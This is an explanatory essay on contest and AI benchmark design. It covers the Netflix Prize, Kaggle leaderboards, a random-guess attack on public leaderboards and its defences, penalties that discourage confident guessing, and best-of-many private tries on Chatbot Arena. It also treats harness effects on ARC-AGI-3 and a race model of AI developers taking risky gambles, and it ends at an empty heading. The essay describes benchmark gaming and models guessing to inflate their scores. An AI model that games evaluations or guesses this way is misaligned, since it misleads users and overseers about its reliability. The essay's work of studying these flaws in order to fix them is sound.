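In October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how customers would rate films. To win, an entry had to be at least 10% more accurate than Cinematch, the company's own system (Netflix, 2006). Teams received more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by about 480,000 anonymous customers, and had to predict another 2.8 million that Netflix had withheld.

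Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so a lower score was better. It randomly split the withheld ratings into two roughly equal parts. Scores on the "quiz" part appeared on the public leaderboard. Only Netflix could see the scores on the "test" part, which decided the prizes. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test part, so the target was 0.8572.

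Netflix also offered a $50,000 progress prize each year for the best entry that improved on the previous winner by at least 1%. Winners had to publish their methods. Once a team passed the 10% target, the other teams had thirty days to do better, and the earlier entry would win a tie.

*Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Fortune, 2009) puts the number of losing teams at 40,000, which probably includes many that signed up but never submitted anything. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) gives 5,169 competing teams. Joseph Sill, who had left a hedge fund job and spent most of a year on the contest, writes that teams improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months but took about 15 more months to reach 10%.

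Copying helped latecomers catch up. A programmer calling himself Simon Funk jumped to fourth place with a technique called matrix factorization, which describes each customer and each film with a list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Funk explained the method on his website, and it became the leading technique in the contest. Sill started from the paper that BellKor, a team of AT&T researchers, had to publish to collect the first progress prize.

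### Mergers and a tie

Later, teams began to merge. The Grand Prize Team invited anyone who could improve its score to join. Its founders would keep a third of any winnings, and new members would share the rest in proportion to how much they lowered the RMSE, at about $7,000 for each 0.0001. Sill's method of combining models lowered the RMSE by more than 0.0010.

On 26 June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three leading teams, passed the target and started the thirty-day countdown. The Grand Prize Team then joined another coalition to form The Ensemble, which had about 30 members. It kept its name and best scores off the leaderboard so that its rivals wouldn't work harder or recruit more people, and revealed itself less than 24 hours before the deadline.

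BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted the winning entry 24 minutes before the contest closed, according to Netflix, and The Ensemble made its last submission about 20 minutes later. The Ensemble finished first on the public leaderboard, by 0.8553 to 0.8554. Both teams scored 0.8567 on the hidden test set, so the earlier entry won the $1 million.

The thirty-day rule gave rivals time to respond, but it improved Netflix's accuracy very little. The best public score fell from 0.8558 to 0.8553 in that month, an improvement equal to about 0.05% of Cinematch's error.

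### Bold methods or blends of many models

Both finalists combined the predictions of many models. Blending works because different models make different mistakes. If two models have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation r, the RMSE of their average is

RMSE of each model × √((1 + r) / 2).

If two models each have an RMSE of 0.90 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their predictions would give an RMSE of 0.877, an improvement of 2.5%. BellKor used more than 100 models to win the first progress prize. By the end of the contest, The Ensemble had thousands of models and was combining blends of other blends.

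Team members could still try original ideas without making their team's entry less reliable, because the blending step gives a useless model almost no weight. Sill's favourite example is a model that used only the day of the week on which a customer rated a film. It predicted terribly by itself, but it could improve a blend because people gave lower ratings on Mondays.

The rules still rewarded small improvements much more than new ideas. Sill thought he had probably spent too long looking for a completely new technique. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three later machine-learning contests, notes that contestants use whatever they think will win, whether or not it is new or their own.

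A sponsor that plans to combine entries could reward variety directly. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a Caltech professor, used the Netflix data for a class project and graded each group on how much its model improved the class's blend, not on the model's own accuracy. Students therefore had a reason to avoid the most popular method. The class's blend improved on Cinematch by about 6%.

### What Netflix used and what its data revealed

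In 2012 two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained that the company had adopted two methods from the first progress prize, one of them matrix factorization. It had not adopted the final blend that won the contest, because the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. Two accounts that seem to conflict can therefore both be true. Sill reports that Netflix put many of the winning techniques into Cinematch, while the statistics glossary entry *Netflix Prize* states that it never used the winning algorithm.

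Netflix therefore used methods that came out of the $50,000 progress prize, but not the system that won the $1 million prize. This comparison slightly understates the larger prize's contribution, since BellKor was also competing for the $1 million when it developed those methods. But Netflix could have avoided some of the problem by scoring entries on running cost as well as accuracy.

The contest also harmed Netflix customers' privacy. Netflix had replaced customers' names with random numbers and altered some of the ratings, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that customers could still be identified. Someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that customer's whole record, and the researchers identified some records by matching them with public reviews on the film site IMDb. A person's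 film ratings can suggest their politics, religion or sexuality.

Netflix announced a second $1 million contest when it awarded the first prize. Customers sued over the released data, the US Federal Trade Commission raised concerns, and Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010. The harm came from releasing the data, not from risks the contestants took, so changing the prize schedule would not have prevented it. A sponsor with sensitive data can instead keep the data on its own computers and have teams submit programs to run there.

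### Two final entries on Kaggle

Kaggle also divides its test data into a public part, which determines the live ranking, and a private part, which determines the final one. Teams can make only a limited number of submissions a day. Before the deadline, each team can choose two submissions to count in the final ranking, according to a Kaggle handbook from Packt. If a team doesn't choose, its two submissions with the best public scores count.

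*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) examines 57 contests. The leader on the public leaderboard won 29 of them, or about half. The winner came from the public top three in 79% of the contests, but one winner had ranked 54th.

A team can choose one cautious model and one bold one as its two entries. To see how much the second entry helps, suppose each of the ten teams in the invented contest may enter two models, and only the better result counts. The nine rivals each enter two standard models. All results are independent, and the hidden test measures quality perfectly.

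| The tenth team's entries | Average of its better result | Chance of winning a single prize | Chance of winning one of four equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard | 70.0 | 5% | 23% |
| One bold | 65.0 | 18% | 28% |
| Two standard | 72.8 | 10% | 40% |
| One of each | 74.1 | 22% | 44% |
| Two bold | 73.5 | 32% | 48% |

With a single $1 million prize, a team that already has a bold model gains about $41,000 on average by adding a standard model and $144,000 by adding a second bold one. Pairing a bold model with a standard one gives the highest average result, but two bold models are more likely to win.

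But if the bold models tend to fail together, with a correlation above about 0.9, the team should enter one bold model and one safe one. This could easily happen on Kaggle, where a team's models often share the same data preparation and competitors share code with each other. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) drew on millions of these shared notebooks and discussion threads. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found that the best entries in a contest to predict photo quality were wrong about roughly the same photos.

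Second entries are useful to a sponsor that wants one excellent result. If each of the ten teams enters a second, independent bold model, the expected best score rises from 88.1 to 93.0. If each team has only one bold model and adds a standard one, the expected best score rises only to 88.6, but the average of the teams' best scores rises from 65.0 to 74.1.

Allowing a second entry can also undo a sponsor's attempt to discourage gambling. When teams had one entry each, four equal prizes were enough to make every team choose the standard approach. With two entries, a team does better by making at least one of them bold (last column of the table), because if one fails, the team still has the other's result. A sponsor that relies on several prizes to limit dangerous attempts should therefore allow only one entry per team.

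### Whether a leaderboard improves the results

A leaderboard can discourage teams that are far behind and motivate those with a chance of winning. Lemus and Marshall found both effects on Kaggle. For each additional standard deviation between its best score and the leader's, a team was about 2.8 percentage points more likely to stop submitting. This effect was close to zero among the strongest quarter of teams. When somebody raised the top score noticeably, submissions fell by about 2% overall, but teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more.

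Every contest in the data had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had to estimate what would have happened without one. They built a model in which each player weighs the effort of another submission against how much it would improve their chance of winning. In the model, showing the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average, though it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests. Leaderboards increased participation most when submissions took a lot of effort relative to the prize, or when strong players' scores varied widely. In the second case, the lead changes often, so a player who is behind has more reason to continue.

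They also ran an experiment with 220 students in 44 groups of five. Each group had ten days to predict the values of an unknown function, and the winner got a $50 gift card. Half of the groups, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. Those groups made about 39 submissions on average, compared with about eight in the others, and their best scores were higher (about 0.22 against 0.16).

This is good evidence that feedback makes people submit more often. It is less clear how much of the effect came from seeing rivals' scores, because the other groups, according to Lemus and Marshall, received no feedback. If those students couldn't see their own scores either, they had little reason to keep submitting. Neither the model nor the experiment measured whether the extra submissions were bolder.

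Unlike The Ensemble, teams on Kaggle also seem to rarely hide good results. Large improvements in the top score arrived fairly evenly over time, with no rush just before the deadline. Lemus and Marshall suggest that a team may not know how good an entry is until Kaggle scores it. The Ensemble had found accurate ways to estimate its own score, so it could judge its entries while keeping them secret.

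### Climbing the leaderboard with random guesses

A team can reach a high place on a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Blum and Hardt show how to do this in a contest with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many sets of completely random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of those sets give.

Each set in the second step did slightly better than chance on the public questions by luck, and the majority vote adds up those small advantages. For k submissions and n public questions, the apparent accuracy is roughly

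50% + 22.5% × √(k / n),

as long as the gain is small. With 500 submissions and 4,000 questions, the final entry would appear to be about 58% accurate. On the hidden questions it would still be right only half the time.

Rounding the scores slightly doesn't prevent this. Blum and Hardt's proof still applies with 4,000 questions if the organiser rounds scores to the nearest 1.6 percentage points. Their alternative, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only when it is clearly better than the team's previous best. It works on the error rate, or more generally on any average loss between 0 and 1:

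1. Before the first submission, set the team's best error to infinity.
2. Calculate the error of each new submission on the public test data.
3. If it is lower than the best error by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, make it the new best error and show it.
4. Otherwise, show the old best error again.

Under the Ladder, most random submissions reveal almost nothing. Out of 500, only about seven would beat all the earlier ones even if no margin were required, and a majority vote among seven random sets gains very little. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's largest error grows no faster than (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), so it rises very slowly as submissions increase. With ordinary scoring, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n).

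Choosing η in advance is hard, so they also give a version that calculates the margin. For each test question, it subtracts the old best entry's loss from the new entry's loss. The margin is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. Suppose there are 4,000 questions, and exactly one of the two entries is right on 10% of them. The margin is then about 0.5 percentage points, so the new entry needs more than 20 extra correct answers before the team sees any improvement.

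Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of Kaggle's photo-quality contest from 1,785 real submissions. The rankings changed little, and in the final top ten only sixth and eighth place switched. This suggests that an organiser could use the Ladder without disrupting honest competition, though this contest was an easy test in that it had little overfitting to correct.

The method has two known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can itself allow severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one entrant controls several accounts, the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to their number.

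### How much overfitting happens in practice

Ordinary contestants seem to overfit much less than an attacker could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most contests, the two scores rose together. If teams had been tuning their entries to the public data, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. Even among the top tenth of submissions, any overfitting usually amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

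Five of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy had noticeably larger gaps. These contests had very small test sets or had not split their data randomly. One used a test set of brain recordings from only seven people, and another had 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

The winning entry in the Netflix Prize improved on Cinematch, Netflix's own recommendation system, by 10.09% on the quiz data used for the public leaderboard and 10.06% on the hidden test data. So even after nearly three years of leaderboard feedback, almost none of the improvement came from overfitting to the quiz data.

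Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing test data make results more reliable. Their data can't answer this, because Kaggle limited how often teams could submit. The contests also date from 2019 or earlier, when people did much more of the work by hand. Automated searches may behave differently. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that try many settings for a learning algorithm and keep the one with the best validation score. In about 40% of searches, it found at least some "overtuning", which means switching to a setting that does worse on new data than an earlier choice.

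An AI agent that submits an entry, reads the score and revises its work hundreds of times is closer to such a search than to a person submitting a few times a week. None of these studies examined contests with many AI agents, so an organiser who expects many agents to enter should not assume the 2019 results still hold. The organiser should apply submission limits to each verified person or company, because agents make it easy to run many accounts.

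### Choices for the organiser

More frequent scores help teams improve but give an attacker more information. Halving the number of submissions reduces the false gain from the random-guess attack by about 30%, and so does doubling the public test data. With 500 submissions, the attack reaches an apparent accuracy of 58% on a public set of 4,000 questions, but only 51.6% on a set of 100,000. An organiser with plenty of data can allow many submissions, while one with little data should set strict limits and shouldn't rely on the Ladder to make up for a tiny test set.

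Hiding the ranking near the end of a contest, or "going dark", prevents trailing teams from calculating exactly how large a gamble they need and stops everyone from copying a late leader. But it could also discourage teams when that would do the most harm, since about 20% of submissions in Lemus and Marshall's data came in the last tenth of the contest. A sponsor that uses only the best entry should probably leave the ranking up. If the sponsor needs reliable entries from many teams, it could hide rivals' scores for the last week or two while still showing each team its own. No study discussed here has tested this compromise.

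News of progress can also be useful early on, when teams don't know whether the problem can be solved. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models a contest in which news of a rival's progress shows that success is possible but can make teams that are behind work less. The organiser can use interim prizes to control when this news comes out.

Teams should choose their final entries before anyone sees the hidden scores. DrivenData, another contest platform, has run contests that automatically counted each team's best hidden score. One entrant objected that they could submit predictions of x, x + 1, x − 1, x + 2 and x − 2, and be scored on whichever happened to do best. The organisers of a contest on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had planned to let teams choose after seeing the private ranking. In *Final submission instructions and updates*, they dropped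 the plan because it would favour teams with many varied entries, and instead let each team choose up to five without seeing the scores. Picking the best of many tries is a larger problem in AI benchmarks, where developers can try many times in private.

The hidden test must also be large enough to separate the top teams. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on a share d of the questions, and the better model's true accuracy is higher by g. To rank the better model first 95% of the time, the organiser needs about

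n = 2.7 × d / g²

hidden questions.

| True gap in accuracy | One model right and the other wrong on 2% of questions | One model right and the other wrong on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 540 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 points | 2,200 | 10,800 |
| 0.1 points | 54,000 | 271,000 |

So the suggested minimum of 10,000 is about enough to separate models half a point apart, but top teams are often closer than that. In the photo-quality contest, which had 8,400 private examples, Blum and Hardt tested whether the public leader was really better than each of the next nine. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth- and ninth-place entries differed significantly from the leader.

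Even the Netflix Prize's hidden test, with about 1.4 million ratings, could barely separate its finalists. If their predictions typically differed by a tenth of a star, chance alone would shift the gap between their scores by nearly 0.0001, the smallest difference that Netflix recorded. An organiser can announce beforehand that it will split the prize if the leading scores are too close to distinguish. Under that rule, the Netflix finalists would have shared the $1 million, which instead went to the team that submitted 20 minutes earlier.

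## Scoring AI benchmarks so that guessing and repeated tries do not pay

AI developers compete for high benchmark scores because these can attract customers and investment. The opening of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, listed scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2025* notes a common complaint that developers train for the tests to get high scores to advertise.

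A developer can raise its benchmark score without building a better model, and each way of doing so needs a different fix. The model can guess on questions it can't otherwise answer, the developer can test many versions and publish only the best, or the developer can choose a set-up that suits its model.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 5% sure of its answer still gains 0.05 points on average by giving it, so it should never leave a question blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may rate such an admission below an answer that contains factual errors.

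They argue that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. Developers use benchmark scores to decide which training methods to keep, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an example with two OpenAI models that answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show how the models would rank under different penalties for a wrong answer.

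| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher on plain accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. A penalty of more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse their order.

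To choose the penalty, an organiser can set a confidence target t, the lowest chance of being right at which it wants a model to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would correspond to a target of about 67%.) On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of one-third of a point is enough to make blind guessing worthless.

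Unlike the accuracy multiplier in the AI Cyber Challenge, this penalty costs a model with no points as much as it costs the leader.

Kalai and colleagues also want the organiser to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. When they told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower than o4-mini earlier because it was cautious, not because it knew less. Answering more questions added nearly ten wrong answers for each additional right one.

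They then tested whether scoring with a stated penalty would favor a simple method for reducing errors. A model answered each question twice and left a blank if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer watching only accuracy would have dropped the method. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Models from Google, xAI and Anthropic also improved.

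At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing, even though the penalty was stated. Stating a penalty therefore reveals overconfidence but doesn't correct it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely say how serious a mistake would be when they ask a question. A model might learn to be careful only when a penalty is stated.

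### How rankings change when errors cost points

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark that already deducts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its index is

100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions,

which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a confidence target of 50%. The approximate figures below follow from the accuracy and error rates that Jackson and colleagues report.

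| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index because it made fewer mistakes. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have scored zero and come fourth.

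That result is reasonable if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but nobody would want to use the program. An organiser should therefore publish accuracy next to the penalised score. Publishing only the error rate would be worse. In the September 2026 standings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the model least likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined most questions.

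In the same standings, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43, although Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The formula implies that Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 3, its answers would have scored about −5. A penalty of 1 may therefore be too small for an organiser whose users need reliable facts.

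A developer that cares about rank may still want its model to guess when its confidence is below the target, for the same reason that a trailing team gambles. This is less likely to work on a longer test. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a model is 40% sure of each of its answers on a tenth of the questions. On a test of 100 questions, guessing on those ten loses 2 points on average but has a 17% chance of raising the score. On a test of 6,000 questions, guessing on 600 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of raising it, provided the guesses are independent. A long test with a penalty for wrong answers therefore discourages guessing even by a developer that would take any gamble to finish first.

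### Private tries on Chatbot Arena

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing the luckiest. In April 2025, this practice became the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

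Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images, and that Google had tested ten. The site did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they didn't release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result.

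The earlier formula for the expected best score shows how much this can raise a score by luck. If all n versions are equally good, their scores differ only through measurement error, and the best score overstates their quality by e(n) standard errors on average. For 27 versions, that is 2.00 standard errors.

| Versions tested | Overstatement in standard errors | Overstatement if one standard error is 5 points |
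|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

Private tries affect rank even more than they affect the score. Suppose the ten teams in the invented contest are all equally good and only measurement error separates them. If one team can test 27 versions and the others only one each, its chance of finishing first rises from 10% to 75%, because it has 27 of the 36 tries. If every team can test 27 versions, each team's chance returns to 10%, but the winning score is about 2.8 standard errors too high.

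Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain in Arena points, but their paper gives two different results. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text reports about 50 points for 20. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

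If the standard error is about 5, the formula gives the same 11 points, and Meta's advantage from luck alone would be about 10 points. A model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51% of votes, so the lead is weak evidence of quality, but it can still change the ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the error margins overlap. Luck would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. But a developer that published only the 1069 would be reporting a score raised by luck.

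*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the objections to the simulation, makes the stronger point that versions of a model can differ in quality, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find the best version. In the ten-team contest, if a team could build 27 independent bold systems, the best of them would score about 95, and that score would reflect real quality.

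The two effects can be separated. If the versions' true quality has a spread of τ and the standard error is s, the best of n versions overstates its own quality by

e(n) × s² / √(s² + τ²).

With a true spread of 15 points and a standard error of 5, the best of 27 versions scores about 32 points above the average one. About 28 of those points are real and 3 are luck. The harm then falls mostly on rivals with fewer tries, who lose the chance to find a better version. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately.

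The programmer Simon Willison criticised the operators' first response for avoiding the main issue, that developers could hide the scores of dozens of failed versions. The size of the bias doesn't settle this complaint, because someone choosing a supplier would learn something from knowing that 26 of its 27 versions did worse.

LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This helps, but 60% of the luck remains if the 3,000 votes used to choose the model still count. It would be better to choose the version with one set of votes and calculate its published score only from votes cast afterwards. That removes all the luck, however many versions the developer tried, but a precise score takes longer.

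Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private versions at a time. This limit also reduces how much test material a developer can collect. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Collecting new votes would not correct for such tuning, because new voters may share the old voters' tastes.

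### One model with two scores

A benchmark also measures the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games used in the 2026 ARC Prize, shows how much the harness can matter. Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched it (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

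In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the model's difficulty to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long.

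OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison favours OpenAI because the public games seem to be easier. Sol scored 13.3% on them with the official harness, above its official score of 7.8%.

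ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses and published the results on launch day. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the scores and total costs at four levels of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

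| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Choosing the best score for each harness is a small case of publishing the best of several tries, though it hardly matters with the adapter, where all four scores are above 98%.

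OpenAI defends the higher figure by arguing that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses these settings in its own products, so a test without them measures a product nobody uses. Supporters of the standard harness argue that it gives every model the same tools, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this side and criticises OpenAI for basing a large claim on the 99.9%.

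According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposed that developers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He accepted that different settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable if the organiser clearly reports the settings and the cost.

By that rule, the 99.9% is a fair figure for what a customer can get from Astra, and prospective buyers should use it. Ranking it against another model's score on the standard harness would be unfair. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% officially. Someone who compared Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.16% would credit Astra with a difference that a change of harness can remove. An organiser should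 publish every model's score on the standard harness, plus its score on a general-purpose set-up that the developer names before seeing any hidden results.

A better harness can also be much more expensive. On the older ARC-AGI-2 tasks, software from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The adapter for Astra raised the score and lowered the cost. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether a harness raised or lowered the cost.

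The rules must also cover cases where a model refuses a task or hands it to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is better, since customers may differ on whether the substitute is acceptable.

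### What to publish with each score

An organiser can combine these repairs in one publication standard. Each part has a cost, and none of them covers every kind of risk.

| What to publish | Main cost | Risk left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Every declared entry, with its score | Developers have to reveal weak or unreleased versions | Scores can still overstate quality if developers practise on similar tests elsewhere |
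| Results on a hidden test | The organiser has to keep writing new tasks, and outsiders can't check them | The tasks may not resemble real use |
| Correct, wrong and blank answers under a stated penalty | A separate run for each penalty | Some wrong answers do far more outside harm than others |
| Several runs and their spread | Five runs of Astra with the adapter at high effort would cost about $94,000 | A fault that affects every run |
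| The set-up and the total cost | Little money, but developers have to disclose their settings | Spread of performance and outside harm |
| The worst run and the worst category of task | Many more tasks in each category | Dangers that none of the tasks tests |

Declared entries work only if the developer registers them before seeing any scores. Otherwise it can describe a failed version as an experiment and leave it out. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep an unreleased model secret, so the organiser could hold back its name until release but publish the number of versions straight away. Readers could then use that number to correct for luck.

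To test a commercial model on hidden tasks, the organiser usually has to send them to the developer's computers, which gives the developer a chance to see them. ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses for this "semi-private" because they could leak, and keeps a separate private set for its contests. Replacing some tasks each year would limit the damage from a leak, but would also make scores from different years harder to compare.

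Repeated runs on the same questions don't show how much a model's score depends on which questions were chosen. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found so little variation that they use a single run. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8 on the benchmark's index, but a different set of 6,000 questions from the same fields could change that by about a point in either direction. The organiser should report the error from the choice of questions as well as the variation between runs, because a small spread between runs can make a ranking look more certain than it is.

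The cost of a run is easy to publish, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* already plots it against the score. The *Leaderboard* also counts unfinished tasks as wrong, so developers can't raise their average by skipping hard tasks.

Worst-case results matter most to a user who can't tolerate a failure, like the sponsor who needs all ten systems to work. But the worst of several runs looks bad partly through bad luck. The lowest of ten equally good runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations below their average. Rare failures also take many tests to find. If a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 tasks, the organiser needs about 3,000 independent tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

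This standard does not reward developers for trying new methods, so an organiser that wants novelty has to pay for it separately. An organiser with little money should start by publishing the number of entries, the set-up and the cost, since it already has most of that information. It should then pay for new hidden tasks before it pays for more runs, because running a leaked test ten times would only give a more precise estimate of a score distorted by the leak.

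## Applying the analysis to the race between AI developers

A publication standard needs an organiser to enforce it, and nobody organises the race between the companies that build the most advanced AI. Benchmarks rank their models, but the main prize is market position. No rule fixes how many companies can win it or when the race ends. A bad enough failure by one company could also harm everyone, including its rivals.

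The cut-off argument still applies wherever a company's reward depends on its place, but a company's gamble can now harm its rivals as well as itself. In the ten-team contest, a team whose bold attempt fails loses only its own chance at the $1 million. Suppose instead that each bold attempt has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the prize for everybody. If the other nine teams choose the standard approach, a team still raises its chance of collecting the prize from 10% to 19.8% by going bold. If the other nine are bold, going bold raises its chance from 2.4% to 6.0%. All ten teams therefore go bold, the chance of a disaster reaches 40%, and each team has a 6% chance of the prize instead of the 10% it would have if they all chose the standard approach.

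Each team would still choose the bold approach even if every bold attempt had a 50% chance of causing the disaster, which would make the disaster almost certain. A ban on the bold approach would leave all ten teams better off, but none gains by giving it up alone. This calculation counts only the lost prize, so teams that feared for their own lives would give up the bold approach at a lower risk of disaster.

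### Trading safety for speed

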